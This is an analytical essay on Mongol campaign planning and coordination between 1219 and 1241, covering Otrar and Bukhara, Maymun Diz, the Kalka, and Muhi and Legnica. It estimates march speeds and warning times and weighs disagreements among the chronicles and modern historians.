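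Even with an agreed date, columns could count on arriving together only if the plan allowed spare days, so that the faster ones could wait. A column with 600 km to cover needs 24 days at 25 km a day but 30 days at 20 km, so a little snow or poor grass could make it six days late.

### What the commanders settled beforehand

Juvaini says that when the Mongol princes met to plan a great campaign, they brought out the rolls of Chinggis's laws and followed them in placing their armies. Before the march of 1219, Chinggis instructed his sons and senior officers and decided who would form the wings and the vanguard. But by Juvaini's account, he split the columns only after all the troops had gathered at Otrar, on the enemy's frontier, so each leader could receive his task there, along with the latest news.

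Orders passed down quickly. The commander of a tumen told ten men, each in charge of a thousand. Each of them told ten more, and so on, until the order reached 10,000 soldiers in four steps. Anyone who moved to another unit without permission faced execution, which helped commanders keep track of their men. Juvaini is flattering the Mongols when he claims that men summoned to a certain place at a certain hour were never early or late by "a twinkling of an eye". His comparison with other kings, who needed months or years to equip an army, is more useful.

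Scouts and local guides supplied what the council could not know. The commanders also had to choose their own methods at each town.

### Practice in the nerge

The Mongols practiced moving in separate bodies in the *nerge*, a great encircling hunt that the khan held at the beginning of winter. Juvaini describes it in detail. Scouts first found out what game there was. The army then formed a right wing, a left wing and a center, spread out around a huge area and drove the animals inward for one to three months. Messengers kept the khan informed of where the game was and how plentiful it was. If an animal broke through, the officers responsible for that part of the line were beaten or even put to death. Men who stepped ahead of the line or fell behind it were also severely punished.

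The drive ended when the ring was two or three farsang (about 12 to 18 km) across. The men then joined ropes, hung felt over them and stood shoulder to shoulder. The khan hunted first, then the princes, the officers and finally the soldiers.

A ring of that size is 38 to 57 km around. At one man per meter, closing it would take about 38,000 to 57,000 men, or four to six full tumens. Juvaini may have exaggerated the size, or the ropes may have filled long gaps. Even in a much smaller hunt, men would have learned to keep pace with others they could not see.

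Smith notes that the Mongols used the nerge in battle as well as in hunting. Juvaini thought war resembled the hunt "in every detail", but an enemy army, unlike frightened animals, can gather its strength and attack one part of the ring.

### Four columns from Otrar

Otrar was Khwarazm's main frontier city on the Syr Darya, which Timokhin's *The Conquest of Khwarezm by Mongol Troops (1219–1221)* describes as the country's northern border. Jackson's *The Mongols and the Islamic World* (2017) divides the Mongol attack into four parts. Chinggis's sons Chagadai and Ögedei besieged Otrar. His eldest son, Jochi, went down the river, and 5,000 men went up it. Chinggis and his youngest son, Tolui, headed for Bukhara.

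The table gives straight-line distances, so the real marches were longer. The last column shows how soon a rider covering 150 km a day could have brought the news to Sultan Muhammad, if the sultan was at Balkh, south of the Oxus.

| Target | Force | Distance from Otrar | Date | News reaches Balkh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otrar | Chagadai and Ögedei | – | Late 1219 to early 1220 | 5 days |
| Jand, on the lower Syr Darya | Jochi | 315 km | Probably April 1220 | 6 days |
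| Khujand, on the upper Syr Darya | 5,000 men, later many more | 305 km | Siege still going on after Samarkand fell | 3 days |
| Bukhara | Chinggis and Tolui | 470 km | February or early March 1220 | 3 days |
| Samarkand | Chinggis, joined by Chagadai and Ögedei | 370 km | Fell about 17 March 1220 | 2 days |

Juvaini says Otrar held out for five months and its citadel for another month, which is probably too long. Chinggis spent the summer of 1219 on the Irtysh, roughly 1,400 km from Otrar. If he left at the end of August and covered 25 km a day, he arrived in late October at the earliest. Chagadai and Ögedei then had to finish the siege in time to join him at Samarkand by the middle of March, which leaves about four months. Encyclopaedia Iranica's entry on Otrar makes only the safer claim that the siege was lengthy.

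Jochi first sent a Muslim merchant to persuade the town of Suqnaq to surrender. The townspeople killed him, and Jochi's men took the town after seven days of fighting in relays. Jochi had planned to rest his army on the steppe and leave Jand alone. But his next envoy, Chin-Temür, talked his way out of Jand and reported that its people were weak and divided. The sultan's commander there had already fled. Jochi changed his mind and took Jand with hardly any fighting.

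Juvaini dates Jochi's arrival at Jand to 21 April 1219, before the army had spent its summer on the Irtysh. If he was wrong by one year of the Muslim calendar, the true date was 10 April 1220, more than three weeks after Samarkand fell. Jackson suggests that Jochi later moved onto the steppe to stop the nomads there from reinforcing the sultan or sheltering his fleeing troops. Jochi could do that without meeting the other columns on a particular day.

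The force that went upriver took Fanakat on the fourth day but could not take Khujand. The commander there, Temür Malik, had a thousand men in an island fortress out of range of bows and catapults. By Juvaini's count, the Mongols eventually gathered 20,000 soldiers and 50,000 conscripts against him, some of them from Bukhara and Samarkand, so the siege can't have ended before those cities fell.

When Temür Malik escaped down the river by boat, news of him reached Jochi early enough for Jochi to post troops on both banks at Jand and build a bridge of boats across the river. Temür Malik heard about the trap and left the river for the desert before he reached it. Messages between columns could therefore be useful when they only had to travel faster than a boat, although Juvaini tells the story as a heroic tale and may have embellished it.

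### The road to Bukhara

Jackson reports that Chinggis chose Bukhara after learning at Otrar how strongly the sultan had fortified Samarkand. At 25 km a day, the 470 km from Otrar to Bukhara would have taken about 19 days.

Juvaini writes that a Turkmen guide led Chinggis's army along a little-used road, which people afterwards called the Khan's Road. Juvaini himself traveled on it in 1251–1252. In his account, the army arrived unexpectedly at Zarnuq, a small town near the Syr Darya, not at Bukhara. Popular histories instead present the march as a masterstroke of surprise. *The Blood Clot*, a chapter of one such history, has Chinggis cross the Kyzyl Kum desert on an unknown track because nobody expected him there.

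The army then came to Nur, the modern Nurata. The vanguard had cut down trees in nearby gardens to make ladders, and the watchman mistook the riders carrying them for a merchant caravan. Even after the Mongols identified themselves, the people of Nur did not believe that Chinggis had come in person. They negotiated, surrendered and sent him food, so the army's presence was not a secret by the time it moved on.

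Nur lies about 140 km from Bukhara and 150 km from Samarkand. Until Chinggis left Nur, the defenders could not tell from his position which city he would attack. He needed five or six days to get from there to Bukhara, while a rider needed about one, so the city could have had four or five days of clear warning.

It is not certain when Chinggis reached Bukhara. Juvaini says he arrived at the beginning of the Muslim year 617, which started on 8 March 1220. But Jackson gives the historian Juzjani's date of 17 March for the fall of Samarkand, and nine days is too short for Chinggis to take Bukhara, march more than 220 km and besiege Samarkand. Juzjani and another contemporary, Ibn al-Athir, put his arrival in February, which fits much better.

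### What the sultan knew, and what his garrisons could do

Muhammad had known for years that the Mongols were dangerous. His envoys had visited the Jin capital after it fell in 1215 and reported great heaps of bones. His army had fought an inconclusive battle with Mongol generals. The quarrel that led to the invasion began when his governor at Otrar killed a party of merchants from Mongol territory. Davis (2022), in *The Shah and the Great Khan*, dates the killing of a Mongol ambassador there to 1217, two years before the invasion. According to Juvaini, Chinggis sent envoys to announce that he was coming. But Muhammad could not know where each column would go after Otrar.

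Sultan Muhammad of Khwarazm divided most of his army among the towns between the Syr Darya and the Oxus, and withdrew south of the Oxus himself. Jackson thinks he may have feared a battle in the open and expected nomads to fail at sieges. He also distrusted many of his own troops.

Garrisoning each town greatly reduced the response time there, because the soldiers were already behind its walls, but it meant that bringing the garrisons together took far too long. A rider who left Nur as soon as Chinggis turned towards Bukhara would have reached Samarkand in a day. If the Samarkand garrison had then set out at once and marched 20 km a day, it would have needed another 11 days to reach Bukhara, or 12 in all. Chinggis needed no more than six. If the garrison's commander had first asked the sultan at Balkh for permission, waiting for the answer would have added about four days.

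Part of Bukhara's garrison left the city, and the Mongols destroyed that force near the Oxus. The citizens opened the gates the next day, although the defenders of the citadel fought on for some time. Samarkand, which people had expected to hold out for years, surrendered after about two days of fighting, and its citadel fell soon afterwards.

A larger garrison would not have solved the problem. Juvaini gives Otrar 60,000 defenders and Samarkand 110,000. These figures may be several times too high, since modern estimates of the sultan's whole army range from 40,000 to 400,000. But even if they are right, the two garrisons could not help each other. Davis stresses that because the sultan's troops were divided, the Mongols rarely faced a Khwarazmian army in the field.

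Otrar and Khujand gained time by resisting, but it was of little use because the sultan was not assembling an army to relieve them. Jackson argues that losing a single great battle might have been better for the townspeople, since they would then have had to surrender without a fight. Instead, the garrisons encouraged them to resist, and the Mongols punished them for it.

### The roads to Maymun Diz

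The campaign against the Assassins in 1256 is better evidence for planned convergence. Hülegü divided his army at Bistam, in northern Iran, and set out for Maymun Diz on 2 September. Three more tumens came from the Golden Horde, the western Mongol state that Batu's family ruled. Smith reconstructs five routes:

| Force | Commanders | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Center | Hülegü | Firuzkuh, Demavend and Rayy |
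| Left wing | Ket Buqa and Tegüder | Semnan and Khwar |
| Right wing | Buqa Temür and Köke Ilgei | Mazandaran and the Caspian shore |
| Golden Horde, one tumen | Quli | Khwarazm and Dihistan, east of the Caspian |
| Golden Horde, two tumens | Balaghai and Tutar | Through the Caucasus, past Darband |

Hülegü arrived on 7 November, and Smith says the other forces came at almost the same time, on what he calls a fixed timetable. This was practical because the wings had about as far to go as the center, so they could travel at the same pace, and because the plan gave them plenty of time. Hülegü took 67 days, but he would have needed only 44 at 9 miles a day, his pace on the faster parts of the journey from Mongolia. A column could therefore lose three weeks to bad weather and still arrive on time.

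The plan did not depend on every column reaching Maymun Diz. The right wing was to cross the mountains and attack the castle if it could. Otherwise, it was to block the road so that the Assassins' leader could not get help from another castle, Girdkuh, or escape to it.

The Mongols then surrounded the castle in seven rings, nearly six leagues around, according to a Persian historian. If these leagues were farsang, the circuit was about 36 km, close to the smallest ring in Juvaini's account of the hunt. The target also helped, because columns can meet around a castle much more easily than they can trap an army that can leave before the last column arrives.

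### Why separate roads saved grass

Dividing the army also spread the grazing. By the forage formula, a full tumen strips about 1.4 square miles of good pasture a day. If the five tumens at Bistam had followed one road at 6 miles a day, they would have eaten a strip more than a mile wide for the whole journey:

5 × 1.4 square miles ÷ 6 miles = 1.2 miles

A wing of two tumens on its own road needed less than half a mile, and Hülegü's single tumen needed about a quarter of a mile. In mountain valleys, where pasture is often narrow and patchy, this could determine whether the animals at the back found anything to eat. Using separate roads would have helped even if the columns had no enemy to surround.

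Marching in separate columns reduced the demand for pasture in any one place only until the columns met. Eight full tumens would have needed about 130 square miles of good pasture for the twelve days at Maymun Diz, where the horses were already thin.

### What could go wrong

A divided army risks defeat in detail, in which the enemy beats its parts one at a time before they can help each other. The 5,000 men on the upper Syr Darya were badly exposed. If a large force from Samarkand had attacked them near Khujand, their messenger would have needed three days to reach Otrar at 100 km a day, and help would have taken at least another twelve. The Mongols escaped this danger because the sultan's garrisons seldom came out to attack a column.

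His son Jalal al-Din showed that a field army could defeat Mongol forces. In 1221, in what is now Afghanistan, he beat an advance force and then a larger army at Parwan, as Jackson describes. Chinggis had to pursue him in person and destroyed his army on the Indus that November.

Hülegü ran a similar risk at Baghdad in 1258. The two tumens coming from Anatolia met the caliph's field army west of the city, and Smith says the fighting was indecisive at first. The Mongols won by opening the dams of a lake and flooding their opponents.

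Distance also made a plan hard to change. A commander could change his own part, as Jochi did at Jand, but he could not quickly change anyone else's. If Chinggis had lost at Bukhara, Jochi, about 570 km away across the desert, might have kept to the plan for a week without knowing.

### Planning and hindsight

The Mongol campaign of 1219–1220 may have been less closely coordinated than its success suggests. In Juvaini's account, Jochi left from Otrar and went down the Syr Darya, away from the Ferghana valley. Weapons and Warfare's *Khwarezmid Empire (1190–1220), on the eve of the Mongol conquests*, a popular account, instead has Jochi and the general Jebe cross high passes in winter to Ferghana, where fast couriers were to bring them the khan's latest orders. That would mean the invasion followed a single plan, with forces converging from hundreds of kilometers apart. A smaller force could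 still have gone through Ferghana, but couriers crossing enemy country could hardly have directed it day by day.

The better-documented events suggest a looser plan. Chinggis gave each column a region and kept the enemy busy in several places. He changed his target at Otrar, Jochi changed his at Jand, and the force at Khujand had to wait for reinforcements. Only the armies from Otrar and Bukhara clearly met, at Samarkand. The princes could not have known when Otrar would fall, so their orders may simply have been to follow once they had taken it.

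Juvaini's testimony is also much stronger for 1256. He had been traveling with Hülegü for almost a year when the army reached Maymun Diz, but he wrote about the invasion of Khwarazm nearly forty years after it happened. Jackson still considers him the best informed of the main sources on that invasion, despite his confused chronology. Encyclopaedia Iranica reports signs that he never finished revising the book, which may explain why he got some years wrong.

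Even for 1256, part of the timetable has to be inferred. Smith thinks the Golden Horde's part was probably arranged at the council of 1253, because Balaghai and Tutar had been with Hülegü in Mongolia and left when he did. But the council can't have fixed the date three years ahead, since nobody could have foreseen the snow that stopped Hülegü at Shiburghan in January 1256. The council more likely decided who would come and by which road. Messengers could have brought the date later, and Balaghai and Tutar could have waited for it in Azerbaijan, where the Mongols had kept pastures since about 1229.

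## The ride around the Caspian and the battle of the Kalka, 1220-1223

The force that Jebe and Sübe'etei led around the Caspian had no relay posts behind it and was at times more than 3,000 km from a friendly base. The ride is a famous example of Mongol speed, though it averaged only a few miles a day, counting halts.

Sverdrup (2017), in *The Mongol Conquests*, reconstructs the ride in detail. Many of his dates are guesses, because the chronicles often give none.

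| Period | Place | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| May to December 1220 | Iran | Pursuit of Sultan Muhammad |
| Winter 1220–1221 | Mughan steppe, west of the Caspian | Rest, then a battle in Georgia in February |
| March to November 1221 | North-western Iran | Sieges, ransoms and a summer rest in the Zagros foothills |
| Winter 1221–1222 | Caucasus | Passage around Derbent, defeat of the Alans |
| Summer and autumn 1222 | North of Derbent, then the Don | Rest, then an attack on the Kipchaks |
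| January 1223 | Crimea | Sack of the port of Sudak |
| 31 May 1223 | The Kalka | Defeat of the Rus' and Kipchaks |
| Late 1223 | Middle Volga | Defeat by the Volga Bulgars |
| Late summer 1224 | Central Asia | Return to the main army |

### The pursuit of the sultan

At the start of May 1220, Chinggis Khan sent the generals Jebe, Sübe'etei and Toquchar to kill Sultan Muhammad before an army could gather around him. According to the official history of the Yuan, they had about 10,000 men. Jebe rode ahead with 1,000, and Toquchar stayed behind at Balkh.

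They started very fast. According to Sverdrup, they crossed the Oxus around 10 May and fought outside Nishapur, in north-eastern Iran, on 24 May. That is about 675 km in a straight line, so they covered at least 48 km (30 miles) a day for two weeks. But Sverdrup also says they collected a payment from Herat and spent three days storming the town of Zava. That route is about 1,000 km long, and they would have had only 11 days to ride it, or about 90 km a day.

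The Mongols may have crossed the river earlier than Sverdrup thinks. He suggests that news of the crossing made the sultan leave Nishapur on 12 May, but the news could hardly have covered 675 km in two days. An earlier crossing would solve both problems.

Jebe and Sübe'etei approached Rayy, near modern Tehran, from two directions, but the sultan had already left. Near Hamadan he met some of Jebe's scouts and escaped while the Mongols attacked a castle where they thought he was hiding. He then sailed to an island in the Caspian, where he died by December 1220. Even a fast army had trouble catching a small party that kept changing direction. But the chase stopped him from raising a new army. His son had assembled troops south-west of Rayy, a few thousand by Sverdrup's estimate, and they scattered when they heard that the city had fallen.

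### Living without a base

The historian Ibn al-Athir writes in *On The Tatars, 1220-1221CE* that when the Mongols returned to Tabriz in 1221, the city gave them "money, clothes and horses". This casts doubt on his claim that the army needed nothing from outside because its horses could feed themselves.

Ransom suited a small army that could not sustain long sieges. Tabriz paid the Mongols three times. The third time, the man in charge warned that he would fight if they asked for too much, and they accepted what he would give. Nishapur kept its gates shut but supplied food in return for their departure. At Zava, the official in charge refused to pay, and the Mongols, who were short of supplies, stormed the town.

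They also chose resting places to suit their horses. When severe cold near Rayy drove them west in the winter of 1220–1221, they went to the Mughan steppe because they had heard it was good for resting animals. They spent the hottest part of the next summer in the Zagros foothills.

While most of the men were raiding, others guarded the baggage and spare horses. According to the Armenian historian Kirakos, there were wives and children in the camp by late 1221. So the force had something like an a'uruq, but moved it forward as it went. Guarding the camp left fewer men to fight, and Sverdrup guesses that a third of the army stayed there during the first attack on Georgia.

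Toquchar died attacking Nishapur in November 1220, and his troops joined the others the following spring. Local recruits also enlarged the force. A former officer of the ruler of Tabriz brought a reported 6,000 Kurds and Turkomans. Later the Brodniki, freebooters of the western steppe, reportedly supplied 5,000 men.

Keeping in touch with Chinggis also took many men. Rashid al-Din says that 300 to 400 horsemen guarded each messenger. Guarding five messengers at once would have taken 1,500 to 2,000 men, up to a fifth of the original army.

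### Georgia and the Caucasus

In February 1221 the Mongols rode almost to Tiflis (now Tbilisi), the Georgian capital, then retreated about 100 km over four or five days. The Georgians followed. Rossabi credits the Mongol victory to fresh horses, but Sverdrup describes an ambush in which Sübe'etei kept falling back until the Georgians had passed Jebe's hidden force, which attacked them from behind.

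Medieval writers credit the Georgians with as many as 60,000 men. Sverdrup thinks the real number may have been 6,000, against 8,000 Mongols. Çelik, in *The Battle of Kalka and Its Consequences*, puts the Georgian army at 10,000 and places the ambush in a second battle, later in 1221. Sverdrup thinks there was only one major battle, which Ibn al-Athir counted more than once because he had heard about it from several people.

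To go north, the Mongols had to get past Derbent, a fortress that blocked the narrow coastal road between the Caucasus and the Caspian. Sübe'etei asked the local ruler for talks, and the ruler sent ten notables. The Mongols killed one and made the other nine guide them through the mountains in winter.

On the far side they met the Alans, a Christian people of the northern Caucasus, who had allied with some of the Kipchaks. According to Ibn al-Athir, neither side could win the first battle. Sübe'etei then told the Kipchaks that they and the Mongols were one race and offered them plunder if they left. After a few days of negotiation, the Kipchaks accepted. The Mongols defeated the Alans, then attacked the Kipchaks and took back far more than they had given.

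### How the princes decided to fight

In autumn 1222 the Mongols defeated the Kipchaks of the Don and killed their two main leaders. A third, Köten, fled west to his son-in-law, Prince Mstislav of Galich. According to *The Chronicle of Novgorod*, Köten brought horses, camels, buffaloes and girls as gifts and warned the princes of Rus' that the invaders would take their land next. Mstislav argued that if the princes did not help the Kipchaks, the Kipchaks would join the Mongols.

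The princes had enough time to respond. They met in Kiev, agreed to fight, and began to gather their troops on the Dnieper in April 1223, about six months after the Kipchak defeat. The Mongols had not yet attacked the princes, and sent envoys to say that their quarrel was only with the Kipchaks. The princes killed these envoys but spared a second group.

The allies' advantage in numbers is less certain. Çelik puts their army at about 80,000 but notes that another historian gives 30,000. Sverdrup estimates only 8,000 Rus', plus an unknown number of Kipchaks, against a nominal 15,000 Mongols and recruits. By his figures, the allies outnumbered the Mongols only if more than 7,000 Kipchaks came, and he suspects that few did.

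The allies had no single commander. Mstislav of Galich seemed to be in charge, but each prince led his own troops, and the princes of Galich, Kiev and Chernigov were rivals. They had taken several weeks to agree on one large decision, and in battle they would have to agree within hours.

### The retreat to the Kalka

Around 16 May Mstislav of Galich crossed the Dnieper with 1,000 men and defeated a Mongol outpost. Çelik dates the first crossings by the combined army to 23 May. According to the Novgorod chronicle, the army pursued the Mongols for nine days, while Çelik gives eight. Both figures fit a battle on 31 May if the chronicle's count includes the day of the crossing. The chronicle lists these events under 1224, but most historians now accept 1223.

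The retreat was not especially fast. If the allies crossed near the island of Khortitsa, where they had planned to meet, the Kalka was about 190 km away in a straight line, and they needed to cover only 21 to 24 km (13 to 15 miles) a day. That was still more than a large infantry army usually managed, and some of the allies were on foot. If the leading horsemen made 24 km a day and a slower contingent made 19, they would have been 40 km apart after eight days, and the slower troops would have needed two more days to catch up.

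No source gives the distances between the contingents. Sverdrup believes they were far apart, with Mstislav of Galich on the east bank of the Kalka, others still waiting to cross, and Mstislav of Kiev a long way behind.

Mstislav of Galich camped beyond the river and sent the Kipchaks ahead to look for the enemy. The Mongols attacked the Kipchaks, who fled back through the Rus' camp before the troops there had formed up. Some of the princes, including the young Danilo of Volynia, counterattacked and drove the Mongols back for a time. Mstislav of Galich called other units across the river but, in Sverdrup's reconstruction, sent no message to Mstislav of Kiev. Çelik reports the view that Mstislav of Galich did not want to share the victory.

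The prince of Kiev fortified a stony hill above the river and held out for three days. He surrendered after the leader of the Brodniki swore on the cross that the Mongols would let him and his companions go for ransom. The Mongols killed them. Other Mongols chased the fleeing army to the Dnieper, where Mstislav of Galich cut the boats loose to stop them from following him. According to the chronicle, only one man in ten got home.

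The Mongols thus fought the allies one part at a time, as Chinggis had fought the garrisons of Khwarazm. They had the higher tempo because Sübe'etei could order most of his army to attack at once, while the princes were still deciding separately whether to cross, fight or stay put. In the chronicle's account, Mstislav of Kiev was close enough to see the disaster but "never moved at all from his position", so distance doesn't fully explain the allies' failure to act together.

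### What the chroniclers disagree about

The Novgorod chronicler blames the Kipchaks, who "ran away back, having accomplished nothing", and sees the defeat as God's punishment for sin. He calls the Kipchaks cursed and godless, so he was not a fair judge of them. Ognibene (2017), in *Kipchaks in the Battles Against the Tatars*, asks whether they caused the defeats of the Alans and the Rus' or were a scapegoat for the rivalry between the princes.

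In the passages Sverdrup quotes, Ibn al-Athir says that many of the Rus' were unprepared when a great number of Mongols came upon them, and that they fought hard. The two accounts agree that the Mongols caught the army before it was ready. This supports Ognibene's suspicion, because well-prepared troops might have withstood the flight of their advance guard.

The retreat may have been real at first. According to the Novgorod chronicle, the men of the defeated outpost hid their commander, Gemya-Beg, in the ground, but the Kipchaks found and killed him. Pow argues in *The Last Campaign and Death of Jebe Noyan* that Gemya-Beg was Jebe, whom Persian writers called Yeme, the Turkish form of his name. If so, the Mongols lost one of their two commanders about two weeks before the battle. They would hardly have sacrificed him as bait, so the retreat probably became a trap only later.

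Pow's case depends mainly on the resemblance between the names, and other historians have objected to it. A Chinese biography dates Jebe's death to the army's return, which could mean a year later. But Sübe'etei had already used the same kind of retreat in Georgia, so he could have set the trap whether or not Jebe was alive.

### The Volga Bulgars and the journey home

Late in 1223 the Mongols turned north-east towards the Volga Bulgars, a settled people around modern Kazan. The Bulgars laid ambushes in several places, drew the Mongols into them and attacked from behind. Ibn al-Athir, the only detailed source, says most of the Mongols died. He also gives another version, in which about 4,000 set out for home.

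The Bulgars had more or less done to Sübe'etei what he had done to the Georgians. Sverdrup suggests that Kipchak refugees may have warned them. If so, the long ride that gave the Mongols experience also gave their later opponents time to learn about them. If 4,000 of the original 10,000 were left, the expedition had lost 60% of its men, but Sverdrup trusts neither number.

Sübe'etei rejoined the main army in late summer 1224. Sverdrup says he had covered about 6,500 km:

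6,500 km ÷ about 1,580 days = 4.1 km, or 2.6 miles, a day

This pace is similar to that of a migration with sheep. It is probably too low, because straight lines between the main stops in Sverdrup's own account add up to about 8,000 km before the army left the Volga. The journey home would bring the total to roughly 10,000 km, or 3.9 miles a day. Foreign Exchanges' *Today in European history* gives a popular figure of more than 5,500 miles in three years, which is still only about 5 miles a day.

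Hülegü's much larger army was about as slow on its way to Baghdad. Jebe and Sübe'etei could ride far faster for two weeks, but then they rested, besieged towns and waited for winter to pass.

### Reconnaissance, pursuit or conquest

Many historians call the ride a reconnaissance mission. Çelik thinks it became one only after the sultan's death. Pow observes that writers tend to imagine goals for the expedition that the surviving sources do not mention.

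By Sverdrup's account, Sübe'etei asked for permission to go around the Caspian and attack the Kipchaks from behind. Chinggis agreed, perhaps in summer 1221, and gave him three years. Sübe'etei returned almost exactly on time, although a later writer could have worked out the deadline from the date of the return. Sverdrup can't see how the detours against the Rus' and the Bulgars helped with the attack on the Kipchaks, and he concludes that Sübe'etei was also exploring.

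*The First Mongol Invasion of Europe* (2021) argues that Chinggis had a much larger plan, to conquer the whole Kipchak steppe, including its European part. In this view, his son Jochi was to bring the main army but refused because of quarrels with his father and brothers, which delayed the conquest by about fifteen years. This would explain why the Mongols left after winning at the Kalka. But Sverdrup cites a later account in which Jochi did send help to Sübe'etei on the Volga. The origin of that account is unclear, so it can't settle the matter.

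The simplest explanation is that a pursuit grew into a war against the Kipchaks. In 1220 the Mongols could not have planned the battle of the Kalka, which happened because the princes chose to cross the Dnieper. The Mongols learned a great deal on the way, whether or not anyone had sent them to scout.

### What each side had learned by 1236

Sübe'etei went west again with Batu in 1236, so the new army could draw on his experience. He had also been allowed to form a unit from captured Kipchaks and other steppe peoples, some of whom must have known the country.

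The Mongols now came in far greater strength and attacked the Bulgars first. The *Secret History* says that the peoples of the region had put Sübe'etei in a difficult position, which Sverdrup reads as a reference to his defeat. The Mongols therefore probably remembered the lesson, but the order of attack is weak evidence of this, because the northern road from Mongolia led to the Bulgars anyway.

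The Rus' seem to have learned much less. After the Kalka, the Novgorod chronicler wrote of the Mongols that "we know not whence they came, nor where they hid themselves again". When the Mongols returned in the winter of 1237, the princes of Ryazan asked Yuri of Vladimir for help. According to *The Chronicle of Novgorod*, he refused because he wanted to fight separately. Ryazan fell on 21 December, five days after the Mongols advanced against it.

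## Poland and Hungary in 1241: the attack and the defenders' response

King Béla IV of Hungary had years of general warning before the Mongols attacked in March 1241, and he had known for about eleven weeks that they were close to his border. He probably sent out his main call-up only days before they broke through the Carpathians. On 9 April one Mongol army beat the Poles at Legnica (Liegnitz in German), in Silesia. On 11 April Béla lost his army to another at Muhi (also spelled Mohi).

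### The two timelines

After taking Kiev, the Mongols split up. Accounts from the Mongol courts mention five routes, and Pow matches commanders to four of them. Orda and Baidar led the northern army through Poland. Batu, his brother Shiban and Sübe'etei headed for the Verecke pass in north-eastern Hungary. Qadan and Büri crossed the mountains farther east, into northern Transylvania, and Böchek came in from the south.

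| Date | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 1240 | Capture Kiev | – |
| About Christmas | Fight in the lands across the Hungarian border | Béla hears of the attacks and has the passes blocked |
| February 1241 | Orda and Baidar sack Lublin and Sandomierz | Béla holds a council at Óbuda, near Pest |
| Early March | Batu's men tear down the barriers at Verecke | The palatine sends word, and Béla summons his troops |
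| 12 March | Batu's force breaks through the pass | The palatine loses almost all his men |
| 15 March | The vanguard appears near Pest | The palatine reaches Béla |
| 18 March | Orda and Baidar win at Chmielnik, then burn Krakow | The muster continues at Pest |
| 31 March–4 April | Qadan and Büri take Rodna and Bistrița, and Böchek takes Brașov | The royal army leaves Pest |
| 9 April | Orda and Baidar win at Legnica | The royal army is at or near the river Sajó |
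| 11 April | Batu wins at Muhi, and Sibiu falls in the south | The royal army breaks and flees |

Szabó's *The Hungarian view of the battle of Muhi (April 11, 1241)* gives most of the dates for the king's council and muster. The Transylvanian dates come from a set of Latin annals that Pow thinks historians have neglected. These dates show that the columns did not all strike at once, since at least a month passed between the first sacks in Poland and the fall of Rodna.

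### What Béla knew

In the mid-1230s a friar named Julian was preaching near the Volga when a Mongol envoy told him that a great army was coming to destroy Hungary and Germany. According to Postponed World Conquest's *Friar Riccardus. “The Matter of Magna Hungaria” (c. 1236)*, he went home to warn the pope and probably the king. He traveled east again in 1237 and brought back a letter from the Great Khan to King Béla. The Mongols regarded the Kipchaks, whom the Hungarians called Cumans, as their servants, and demanded that Hungary submit.

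Julian also reported that the Mongols had divided their army into four on the borders of Rus' and were waiting for the rivers and swamps to freeze. Postponed World Conquest's *Friar Julian. “Letter on the Life of the Tartars” (1238)* notes that his report of early 1238 circulated widely among bishops and princes. An attentive reader at Béla's court could have learned three years in advance that the Mongols attacked in winter and in several columns. In 1239, Béla still took in the Cuman leader Köten and his people.

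The model of warning time from the start of this report works well with the dates for 1240–1241. Kiev is about 900 km from Pest in a straight line. The vanguard appeared near Pest 99 days after the city fell, and news of the fighting reached Béla in about 19:

99 days − 19 days = 80 days of warning

The Mongols took so long because they stopped to capture towns in Galicia and Volhynia. Once they were through the pass, the defenders had almost no warning, because the vanguard reached Pest nearly as soon as the palatine did.

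Pow and Laszlovszky (2019), in *Finding Batu's Hill at Muhi*, doubt that even a small detachment could have ridden 300 km in three days. If they are right, some of the riders had probably slipped into Hungary before 12 March, which would make the king's scouting look worse.

Ordinary people on the Great Hungarian Plain had little time to respond. *Contextualizing the Mongol Invasion of Hungary in 1241–42* (Laszlovszky, Pow and colleagues, 2018) maps the coin hoards that people buried during the invasion, most of which were in the center and north-east of the plain. The owners had enough time to hide their money, but many never came back for it.

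### Warning, decision or assembly

Béla responded to the news from Kiev by inspecting the Carpathian passes and having men block them with felled trees, according to Sebők. Szabó thinks the mountains and barriers delayed the Mongols for months. That is hard to show, because the Mongols were busy elsewhere for part of that time, and the barriers did not last long once the Mongols reached them.

Szabó writes that King Béla held his council in mid-February and sent the bishops and the heads of the counties home to gather their troops only when the palatine's message came in early March. Sebők writes that Béla began to mobilize after blocking the passes but gives no date. Both could be right if Béla told his men to get ready in winter and called them out in March.

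Suppose the summons went out on 5 March and the army left Pest on 31 March. Both dates are approximate, but they suggest a muster of about 26 days. The next table shows what would have happened if Béla had acted sooner:

| Summons sent | Army ready | Compared with the fall of the pass on 12 March |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December | 20 January | 51 days earlier |
| 15 February | 13 March | One day later |
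| 5 March | 31 March | 19 days later |

Béla clearly had warning in the months before the attack, but he called out his army too late to defend the pass. Even if the February council had issued the summons, the army would have gathered at Pest, 340 km away, just as the pass fell. To defend it, Béla would have had to call out his men in January at the latest.

Béla had reasons to wait. An army gathered in January would have needed food for seven weeks of winter, without knowing when the Mongols would come. The Mongols had also pulled back from the border, which kept news of them from the Hungarians. Béla could guard only some of the routes, and the men he sent to Verecke could not have stopped Qadan or Böchek, who came by other routes.

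The Mongols outpaced the defense of the border, but Béla still raised an army despite his late summons. The Mongols near Pest were too few to attack the muster, and their main force stayed in the north-east. Béla had almost four weeks to assemble his men and about another ten days before the battle.

### Who came and who did not

Béla's army was incomplete, partly because the Hungarians turned on the Cumans, their best-qualified allies. Many Hungarians suspected the Cumans of scouting for the Mongols, and a group of them killed the Cuman leader, Köten. His people left for the Balkans, looting as they went, and on the way they defeated the bishop of Csanád, whose men had mobilized against the Mongols. Béla therefore lost both the Cumans and the bishop's men. Szabó doubts that the Cumans would have saved him, since the Mongols had already beaten every people of the steppe, but the Cumans would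 at least have made his army larger.

Béla had little control over some of the men who did come. He forbade his troops to leave Pest to chase the Mongol riders, because he knew the Mongols used small groups as bait. Archbishop Ugrin of Kalocsa went out anyway. The Mongols fled to a marsh, turned and shot down many of his men. Duke Frederick of Austria also ignored the order. He killed a Mongol leader, became popular with the Hungarians and went home to prepare his own defenses.

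Many nobles did not come. Master Roger describes a nobility so resentful of Béla that some hoped he would lose. Sebők notes that substantial forces in the west of the kingdom were still intact after Muhi, so a good part of the country's strength never reached the battle. Lack of time may have kept them away as much as disloyalty. Szabó plays down the quarrels and points out that the kingdom had sent out more than twenty foreign campaigns in under forty years, but the king could start those when he was ready.

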